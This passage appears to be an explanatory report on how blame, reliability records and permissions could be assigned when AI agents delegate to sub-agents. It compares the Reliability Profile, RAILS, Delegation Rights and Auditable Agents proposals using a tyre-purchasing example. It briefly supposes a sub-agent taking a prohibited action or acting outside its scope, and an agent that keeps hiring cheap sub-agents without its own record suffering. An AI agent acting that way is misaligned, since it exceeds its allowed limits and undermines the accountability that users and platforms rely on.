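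With a Reliability Profile, a failure counts against the whole deployed system. If a bank's agent can delegate to others, its Profile must describe how, and the tests must cover the combined system. If a sub-agent takes a prohibited action, the claim therefore fails for the whole system, and the owner named in the Profile must deal with it. If the fault breaches the limits of a shared platform, the Profiles of all agents that depend on that platform's claim become void. A model's mistake at one bank does not automatically affect Profiles at other banks that use the same model.

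None of the three proposals reports a test of how its approach would divide blame or change an agent's later permissions. The choice matters because an agent's success rate can differ from that of the chain it works in. If each of the three agents independently does its part correctly 98 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds in 0.98³, or about 94 percent, of cases. The workshop should expect about 94 percent if it uses the same chain again, but a client hiring the purchasing agent with different sub-agents should look at the agent's own 98 percent.

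The tyre agent needs one record of its own work and another of how well the agents it chose performed, because a single mark cannot provide both figures. If only the warehouse agent gets the mark, the tyre agent can keep hiring cheap newcomers without damaging its own record. If the mark goes only to the tyre agent, the warehouse agent can go on making mistakes for other clients.

de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, propose a system that decides who was at fault before anyone settles the payment. It would keep separate records for agents, tools and service providers, and publish ratings of the models behind them. It would also distinguish a bad seller from an agent that asked for the wrong thing, as in the case of the brake discs. The proposal comes from a company, Evolutionairy AI, and like the others it needs reliable evidence of who caused the failure.

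*Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent or control the risk. The company that provides an agent would answer for actions outside its scope and for missing logs. The platform the agent visits would answer for weak security and for refusing valid credentials. The user would answer for fraudulent instructions. An honest mistake within the agreed limits, such as choosing the wrong tyre size, does not clearly fall into any of these categories.

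The parties may be unable to apply even a clear rule. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that shows which agent called an outside service, but not which agent had given it the task. The paper proposes measuring the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain of responsibility. If the workshop can do this for 12 of 20 wrong orders, the share is 60 percent. For the other eight, the mark would probably go to the last agent in the chain, because its name is the one in the log.
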